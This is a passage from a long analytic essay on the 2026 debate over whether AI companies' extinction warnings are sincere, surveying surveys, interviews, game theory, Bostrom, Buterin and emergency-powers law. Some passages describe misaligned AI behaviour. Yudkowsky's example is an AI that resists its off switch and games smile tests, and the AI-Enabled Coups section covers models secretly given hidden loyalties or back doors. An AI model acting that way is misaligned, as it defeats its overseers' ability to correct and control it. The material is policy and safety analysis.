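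Some of Kayser-Bril's evidence is weaker than it looks. He says that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. Elon Musk did sign the letter and found an AI company in the same year, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it, and demanding that governments step in would be a strange way to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril also writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down the AI Act a few months after her speech. But the Act became law in 2024 with added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed to loosen it only in November 2025. The silence of the tobacco and nuclear industries can also support the opposite conclusion, that frightening people about a product does not help to sell it.

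AlgorithmWatch's own position is more moderate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by the value of all future generations, because the product is so large that no present injustice can compete with it. They add that the worry is convenient for investors, because either AI stays under control and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. A company can therefore fund research on extinction without changing its business. A proposal to stop training new models is less convenient, because it would hurt the business immediately.

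### "Safety" and the police

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, worries instead that putting AI's present harms under the heading of safety limits what reformers can ask for. He wrote *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) two weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order covered frontier models and also present harms, such as bias in housing and employment, but it treated those harms as safety issues. Chen's warning draws on *The First Civil Right*, a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa.

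Murakawa describes how the Truman administration tried to protect black Americans from white mobs in the 1940s. Officials spoke of a "right to safety", meaning freedom from lawless violence. This implied that violence was acceptable if it followed proper procedure. Liberal reformers therefore set out to make the police more professional, with better training and clearer rules. They meant to help black citizens, but on Murakawa's account they also built up the institutions that later filled America's prisons. Critics of those institutions could complain only that officials had searched or jailed someone improperly.

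Chen expects something similar with AI. A regulator who wants safe AI will require audits, evaluations and reports. A company that uses software to monitor its warehouse staff can meet all these requirements, and the workers will find it harder to object to the monitoring itself once an official has certified it.

This argument describes a drift that doesn't require anyone to be insincere. The historical link spans a long period in which much else happened, since the great rise in American imprisonment began in the 1970s. Protection from lynching was also worth having, whatever came later. But Chen has identified a risk that would remain even if present harms got more attention. A government could take biased software very seriously and still respond only by requiring paperwork.

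### The state as partner

Libertarians and these critics can see the same arrangement and disagree about whether the state or the companies control it. Andreessen feared that officials would let two or three obedient companies run AI under close government direction. Luccioni and LaCroix expect a few large companies to get the rules they want, including licences that smaller rivals cannot afford. They see the state mainly as a partner that supplies what the companies lack. The rivalry with China turns a commercial project into a matter of national security, which makes it easier to justify public help with energy and exemptions from environmental rules. The state is also a customer, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

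Loi and colleagues argue that officials benefit in return. An extinction risk seems to call for a technical solution everybody can agree on, which spares politicians the harder work of deciding who should bear the burdens of AI.

Critics sometimes apply this argument to people it does not fit. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, write that Peter Thiel's and Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Washington and the technology companies do have a partnership, but Thiel and Andreessen entered it as opponents of the safety campaign. Politicians who dismiss the fear of extinction also appeal to competition with China, so those appeals do not depend on that fear.

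Luccioni and LaCroix agree with Lind more about remedies than about what is wrong. Like Lind, they want courts and agencies to apply existing law, and they point to the families suing OpenAI over deaths the families blame on ChatGPT. Unlike Lind, they also want stronger antitrust and labour law and new statutes aimed at particular uses. As a model for regulating a changing field, they cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protected the ozone layer. Governments signed it while the science was still developing and set up expert panels to revise it. Campaigners who want to regulate superintelligence before anyone can prove it dangerous could cite the same treaty.

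### Karpf's dissent

Not everyone in this camp thinks the warnings are a sales technique. After Coxon's resignation, David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the people giving the warnings "do believe what they are saying", but that they are wrong. He traces their belief to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking that has long worried about superintelligence. Many of its members found jobs, friends and partners through it. In his view, they have talked one another into an extreme conclusion, and reporters mistake them for impartial experts. He agrees that the warnings produce a cycle of hype, but describes this as a by-product.

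Coxon gave up a well-paid job, although Karpf expects him to find another soon. Karpf's account fits someone like him better than the marketing theory does, but it does not show that the belief is false. People often get true beliefs from their friends, so the origin of this one is a reason to check the arguments for it, which Karpf's essay does not discuss.

Karpf also says that Rationalists think too highly of their own judgement to accept government regulation, so any restraint they offer will be voluntary and will vanish once it becomes inconvenient. The accord of 29 September partly supports this, since it is voluntary. But in November Amodei proposed letting government block training and releases, which does not fit Karpf's claim, at least on paper.

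Karpf would have wanted strong regulation under a President Kamala Harris, but he does not trust the Trump administration, which he calls "an authoritarian clown show", to regulate. He looks instead to local fights against data centres, which would slow the industry, and hopes that a financial crash will weaken the companies. Like the libertarians, he distrusts the regulator, but he objects to this government in particular and would like to rebuild the state's capacity to regulate.

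### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Most of these writers believe that talk of existential risk distracts from other problems. In Prospect, the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe says that if we regulate for a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Bareis and colleagues argue that the public and politicians have limited attention, so attention to one possible future leaves less for other problems. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that almost none discussed the chips, money, politics or corporate power on which any future AI would depend. This finding covers only part of the debate, because their sample leaves out books and papers that had not been peer reviewed, which they say dominate it.

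In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Critics infer this from four effects they attribute to such talk: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

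Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who minimised the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they grant that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer could spend its effort on removing bias from training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

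Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The paper's arguments vary in strength. Swoboda and colleagues cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety problems to regulators, and take it as a sign that the company was suppressing talk of danger rather than exploiting it. A company could easily do both, by welcoming vague talk about the future and discouraging specific complaints about its current products. The Newsom example is also dated, because he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk in September 2025, though he had kept dealing with deepfakes in the meantime.

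Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the style would be the same for every topic. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how great their impact would be.

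The table shows how headlines about extinction changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Survey | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
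| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
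| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the drop did not recur in the larger third survey. In that survey, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

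This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect opinion within minutes. Stilgoe and Bareis and colleagues are mainly concerned with how legislators use their time and what editors prioritize over several years. Survey respondents can also rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament has to decide which bill to debate first.

Luccioni and LaCroix themselves supply some evidence on that larger scale that the public had not lost sight of present harms. In 2026, when the alarm about extinction was louder than ever, San Francisco and New York State halted the building of new data centres, and Thailand put 49 of them on hold. Opposition to data centres also became one of the few causes with support in both parties in the American midterm elections. The reasons were mostly electricity, water and land.

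Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Those grants reduced funding for work on discrimination or labour conditions only if the donors would otherwise have paid for that work. Open Philanthropy also funds work on malaria and farm animal welfare, so the money might well have gone to those causes instead.

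## The case that the warnings are sincere and warranted

In October 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to critics of the AI companies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He sorts their suspicions into three: that the warnings are marketing, that they distract from present harms and, most popularly, that they are meant to achieve regulatory capture. He calls all three "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders voiced the worry before they had companies, and that such a plot would be stupid.

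Alexander has a stake in the argument, since he wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of his main witnesses. But much of his evidence consists of public acts and documents with known dates, which other people can check.

### Worry outside the companies

Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. If companies had invented this fear to make money, people who don't share in the profits should be less worried.

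His best-known examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10 and 50 per cent. Bengio, a professor in Montreal who had spent his career developing the technology, began campaigning against its dangers the same year and has warned that it could have a "catastrophic impact".

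Alexander writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for one until he resigned. Bengio is the better witness because he had no company to promote and his warning implies that his life's work may have been dangerous. Both men gained attention by speaking out, though they already held the highest honour in their field.

Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun, who isn't worried about AI risk, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The hint that money influences LeCun's view is unfair by Alexander's own standard. Alexander counts early statements in favour of the people who gave warnings, and LeCun dismissed the danger for years before he founded the company.

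### What Amodei said in 2013 and 2017

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and three others to discuss the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. The following January, MIRI (2014) published a summary and a 62-page transcript. It had edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the positions are more reliable than the exact words. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021, more than seven years after the meeting, so he cannot have taken up the subject to promote the company.

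In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky sets out much of the argument that AI is dangerous. Suppose programmers want an AI to make people happy, and it passes thousands of tests in which they check that people smile. Once it is powerful enough, however, it can produce smiles more efficiently by covering the world with pictures of smiling faces. The programmers could not have discovered this from their tests, because the AI lacked that power at the time.

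Yudkowsky also argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. An AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible will build a lower stack if somebody shuts it down, so it has a reason to block its off switch. He knew of no way to design a goal-seeking machine without this incentive.

Amodei doubted much of this. He thought an AI that confused happiness with smiling faces would be strangely designed, and that many of the "potentially world-ending AIs" would make some disabling mistake before they could threaten anyone. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the difference, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. Amodei thought they disagreed mainly about whether people could look inside such a system and see what it was planning. He expected this to be easier than Yudkowsky did.

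Alexander claims that the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. That exaggerates Amodei's position in 2013. He took the possibility seriously enough to argue about it at length, but mostly as a sceptic.

He was more worried by July 2017, when he was working on safety at OpenAI, then a non-profit with about 55 staff. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), a podcast interview, he said he saw no reason in principle why a powerful enough AI could not destroy humanity. He compared the problem to self-driving cars, which had been 99.9 per cent safe for almost a decade but still were not safe enough. A more general machine would act in far more kinds of situation, and an error might quickly do great harm.

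Amodei still rejected MIRI's view that disaster was the likely outcome. He called it a "tail risk", meaning unlikely but very bad, and thought the odds that the safety problem would prove manageable were perhaps better than even. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. He also said he was not trying to slow AI down. That month, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), he told the blogger Jeff Kaufman that the most valuable safety research would also help with present problems.

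By 2026 he wanted a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. AI had become much more capable by then, and he had a company with competitors, so either change could explain why he changed his mind about slowing down. The documents show that his fear came before his company, but they do not rule out that his interests affected what he later asked governments to do.

Sam Altman gave a more dramatic early warning in February 2015, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* records. He announced OpenAI ten months later, a much shorter gap than in Amodei's case. In *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suspects that he emphasized the danger to win support for OpenAI and played it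 down once safety conflicted with profit. Another thinks he probably believed his warning, since Bostrom's book on superintelligence had appeared the year before.

Altman's word alone may not settle the matter. A *New Yorker* article about Altman reported that after OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, its members pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the article in *OpenAI #16* on his blog, thezvi.

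### The people who left

Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat to former employees' shares after it became public, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. He started a non-profit to warn about AI and, according to Alexander, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80 per cent.

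Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei, left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit. He later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI systems reach human level. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that by November 2026 Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", and Kokotajlo's main scenario had AI rapidly improving itself in 2027.

Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He put the chance of human extinction within the decade at 10 per cent, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Malone News, which is hostile to the campaign for regulation, notes that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story eighteen minutes before Coxon posted his first message. He evidently planned the publicity, but a sincere person who wanted people to hear a warning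 would do the same.

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google during the same wave of alarm. His team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Mowshowitz quotes his statement in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

These resignations are strong evidence of sincerity, because someone who did not believe the warning would need another good reason to give up so much. They are weaker evidence of how common the belief is, since employees who stay rarely make the news. They are not direct evidence about the executives either, and Coxon's sincerity is little reason to believe in his employer's, since he accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

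Mowshowitz uses the departures to argue against the marketing theory. He says that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure, and that the most worried feel they have to resign before they can speak. A company that wanted to spread the fear would encourage such talk. Evan Hubinger is a partial counterexample, because he publicly backed Coxon's warning and stayed at Anthropic. But he also admitted that the company had no plan for making superintelligence safe, and a marketing department probably wouldn't have approved that statement.

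### Would a plot make sense?

Alexander also thinks that a corporate plot to frighten the public would be "incredibly dumb". The reaction in the autumn of 2026 supports him. In one poll that Mowshowitz cites, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and in another, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Sanders and Casar proposed to outlaw what the companies were trying to build. Executives who frightened the public to win friendly regulation would have been taking an enormous risk.

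But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and this one may have looked better in 2023 than it did after the backlash. A company could also raise the alarm in public and lobby for mild rules in private. In autumn 2026, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It resembled the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill, but was weaker. Mowshowitz firmly sides with those who fear AI, but in *AI #191* he called the affair "troubling", even after Amodei had explained it. The leak does not show that Amodei doubts the danger, but his public essays are a poor guide to which laws his company will accept.

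### Why a worried company might ask for rules

Many people doubt that anyone who feared extinction would build the machine that might cause it. The broadcaster Erick Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, takes up this objection from David Sacks and JD Vance. The companies usually answer that they are in a race. If one stopped, they say, its rivals would carry on, so each would slow down only if the others did too.

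The table shows the logic for two companies, A and B, which can each slow down to make their models safer or race ahead. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for a company that cares about both its business and human survival. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two competing AI companies both slow down, the technology arrives more safely and each keeps its customers. If only one races, it takes the market from its rival, and both face a greater risk of disaster. If both race, neither pulls ahead and the risk is greatest.

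A should do whatever it expects B to do. If B slows down, A gets 4 by slowing down and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Suppose A thinks B will slow down with probability *q*. Slowing down then gives A an average of 4*q*, while racing gives 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 1. Slowing down is therefore better only if *q* is more than one half.

More competitors make this harder. If A has five rivals, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all five slow down is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If a single racer is enough to spoil the result, A would race, even though every company would prefer that nobody raced.

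Now suppose a law imposes a penalty worth 2 points on any company that races:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Slowing down is now better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both obey, neither is penalized and each gets 4 instead of 1. In this example, any expected penalty above 1 is enough. But if inspectors caught only half of offenders, the penalty itself would have to be more than 2, so a government with weak inspection powers would need harsher penalties.

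A voluntary agreement doesn't change the payoffs in the first table. It can help companies that trust each other, because it makes each more confident that the others will slow down. But if B cared less about the danger and valued winning alone at 5, it would race whatever A did, and A would then race too. The penalty of 2 would still stop them both. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei making this argument for legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

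Amodei had worried about such a race long before he ran a company. In the 2017 interview, which Alexander quotes, he hoped that AI organisations could cooperate as their number grew. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. According to the *New Yorker* article, Hedley suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

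The race explains why a sincere company might ask for regulation, but a cynical one might ask for it too. If the numbers in the table measured only profit, both companies would still prefer a 4 to a 1. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the suspicion that executives want to slow down because the race is costing them so much. Companies can also use the race to excuse almost anything, since each can tell itself that it is more careful than the others. When Amodei founded Anthropic, he added a competitor to the race he feared.

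The table also assumes that A's choice has no influence on B's. In a later essay, Alexander supported a global pause but argued against pressing companies and countries to stop on their own. Mowshowitz disagreed in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that those who stop and raise the alarm influence what others do. If he is right, slowing down alone is worth more than the 0 in the table. Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own when it delayed training its next model by six weeks. In a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said he had described the company's own measures in the hope that others would find them useful.

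### What sincerity leaves open

Sincere people can be wrong. The Breakthrough Journal article sets aside talk of corporate conspiracy and estimates of extinction, and argues for a careful look at how AI could actually cause a catastrophe. It expresses doubt that AI systems act on motives of their own, but accepts that criminals and governments could use them to do terrible damage. Hinton's and Bengio's expertise is a reason to take the larger fear seriously. But experts who believe in the danger disagree widely about its size, and the 2013 conversation shows how much their estimates depend on contested assumptions about machines that nobody had yet built.

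Sincere people can also profit. Amodei said in 2017 that he had no interest in getting rich from AI, and he may have meant it, but Hot Air values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at its stock-market flotation. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects the flotation of AI companies to make many people who care deeply about safety very rich. He thinks some of them will spend the money on changing government policy. The money would give them far more power to act on their beliefs without making those beliefs any less genuine.

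Sincerity does not answer the charge of drift either. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most people who warn about AI are "genuinely sincere", but objects that their proposals would create a permanent class of gatekeepers. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, said at the 2013 meeting that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready for it, and that in many cases this involved the government taking control. He meant this as a reason for hope, but government control is what the libertarian critics fear.

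## The case that both the danger and its remedy threaten liberty

Some writers accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and also fear the powers that governments might take to prevent one. Most of their work is about reducing one danger without making the other worse.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues gave Nick Bostrom's "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras, as their most extreme example of a remedy. Bostrom describes the tag at length in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, but he does not recommend it, and the paper is mainly about dangers other than AI.

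Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided one by luck. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any physics student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the method secret for long.

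The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

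| What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example | What might protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| Powerful actors have reasons to cause destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance that can bind states |
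| Very many people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | An international agreement that states enforce |
| A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by those who try it first |

Bostrom considers pervasive surveillance mainly because of the first danger. He thinks more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, might belong to the "apocalyptic residual" of people willing to devastate civilisation. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss about 80. Changing people's minds would not help much either. If the number of willing people needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing people would lower the chance of devastation by only about 5 percentage points (log₁₀2 ÷ 6).

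Bostrom therefore imagines that everybody wears the tag. Software monitors its feed and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

AI fits the second row of the table better. In a note, Bostrom gives the example of developers racing to build superintelligence. Putting a camera on every citizen would not solve the problem of such a race, and would become relevant only if people could run a dangerous model on ordinary computers, the case that worried Jeremy Howard.

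Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his view, it gives us a reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He also recommends smaller steps, such as requiring background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA, so that not everyone owns a machine for making it.

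He examines three measures without judging whether their benefits outweigh their costs: the tag, imprisoning people who might become attackers, and building a surveillance system in advance but leaving it mostly unused. He takes the last seriously because a new danger might emerge with only hours or days of warning, while the system would take years to build. But he calls it "turnkey totalitarianism", since somebody might switch it on fully.

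Critics who call the tag Bostrom's proposal are therefore wrong, but they have some reason to be uneasy. He develops the case for these powers in detail but gives little more than a short list of their costs. He also arrives at universal surveillance because he asks for a *general* ability to survive whatever technology is invented. Protection against particular dangers would require much less. And because he counts institutions and ideologies as technologies, total surveillance could itself be a black ball.

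### A tyranny that lasts

The economist Bryan Caplan had written about that danger a decade earlier, in a book that Bostrom co-edited. His chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), treats a lasting world tyranny as a global catastrophe in its own right. In a post for the economics website Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

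Caplan's chapter describes two weaknesses that have undermined dictatorships. Dictators die, and their successors may believe less in the system. Officials and subjects can also see that people in freer countries live better. New technology might keep a dictator alive much longer, and a world government would leave no freer countries for comparison.

In a passage he quoted for Econlib (2008), Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring this one about.

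Caplan admitted that his number involved guesswork. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that unaligned AI has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If Caplan's risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5 per cent a century, a twentieth of Ord's. But how much a remedy would change each risk matters more than how large the risks are now. A world government that removed all of Ord's risk but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than ten percentage points would do more harm than good even if the tyranny were no worse than extinction, and Caplan thought it might be worse.

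People who worry about AI often share his concern, since a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats the subject as a pressing problem, and the organisation also steers people into careers in AI safety.

The old regimes also needed huge numbers of informers and clerks. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) writes that America's National Security Agency once collected far more data than it could analyse. It had spent billions of dollars, and the success it could show Congress was finding a single $8,500 donation to a Somali militant group. Ball, a journalist who reported on Edward Snowden's leaks about the agency, argues that language models can now do the analysis, so only policy and budgets stand in the way of pervasive surveillance. He acknowledges that his scenario,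 in which the FBI infiltrates protest groups with AI personas, is hypothetical. But it weakens the comfort Caplan took from history, because a future tyranny might need far fewer loyal people.

### Defence without a central authority

In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but he also distrusted plans to put it in the hands of one responsible body. In informal Twitter polls he ran, majorities said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let any single group monopolise it, whether a company, a government or an international body.

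Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive and decentralised, among other things. Bostrom had long argued for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Buterin adds the political condition that the technology should protect people without making them trust a central authority. His examples include air filters that stop disease from spreading indoors, software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws, and cryptography that lets someone prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are.

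Favouring protective technology works only where defenders can keep up. Bostrom points out that it offers no lasting solution if attackers keep the advantage, and air filters would do little against a superintelligence. Buterin conceded part of this in a second essay in January 2025, because he thought superintelligence might arrive before the defences did. He would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that was not enough, he would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

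Under his plan, large AI machines would stop unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed a new permission every week. The permission would cover every machine or none, so nobody could use it to punish a rival or favour a friend. But because all three bodies would have to sign, any one of them could halt most of the world's AI by refusing, and could demand major concessions in return for its signature.

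AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also favours defence, and recommends using ordinary policymaking to make society more resilient to misuse of AI. It warns that governments which neglect this may be forced into measures that are "more onerous and less effective". On this view, people who fear emergency powers should want the government to do more now.

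### How a small group could seize power

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published the report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. The report argues that AI able to replace those people would remove this protection.

*AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with Davidson, covers three routes to seizing power. In a military coup, someone subverts armed forces that have come to depend on AI. A private group could instead build its own AI-controlled forces. Or an elected leader could use AI to gradually dismantle the checks on his power, which Davidson calls autocratisation.

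Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think three conditions would make a coup easier. Leaders might have AI workers that obey them personally rather than the law. A developer's staff could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass this hidden loyalty on to the models it helps build. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan while everyone else had weaker ones.

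They want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, even when the order comes from the head of the company or the head of state. Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the models, and nobody would have unsupervised use of the strongest ones. Armed forces would buy AI from several developers, so that a back door in one developer's systems would not compromise them all. Legislatures and courts would get capable AI too, so they could keep up with the executive they are supposed to check.

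No experiment supports the full scenario, which assumes AI that can run much of an army or a civil service, but some of the worry doesn't depend on that assumption. In a 2025 piece for the legal research institute LawAI, law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that existing AI could extend what presidents do through emergency powers, law enforcement, control of information and national security operations, all within current legal doctrine. *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (Raul 2026), by a lawyer who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, describes how the government blacklisted the company after it refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, a refusal that would be impossible if the state owned the company.

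Governments need to watch developers, but independent developers are also a check on governments. Plans that merge the laboratories into one government project, as in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, would remove that check. A coup that relied on AI could also make the AI itself more dangerous. The plotters would have to trust it with weapons and government offices, and would have few people left to stop it if it turned out to have aims of its own.

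### Setting the limits first

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar and a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, starts from the law that governors and presidents would use in an AI disaster. He does not dismiss the danger, and he titled an earlier article *Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency*. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) examines how American state governments could keep operating after such an emergency.

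The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published in October 2026, sets out Frazier's argument. Many state emergency laws, written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many of these laws let a governor who declares an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. Frazier thinks public fear makes it more likely that somebody will use these powers against AI. He cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity.

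He wants legislators to change these laws before an emergency, while nobody knows who will be using them. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective findings, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's internal warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it. Each renewal would need a new vote and fresh evidence. The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

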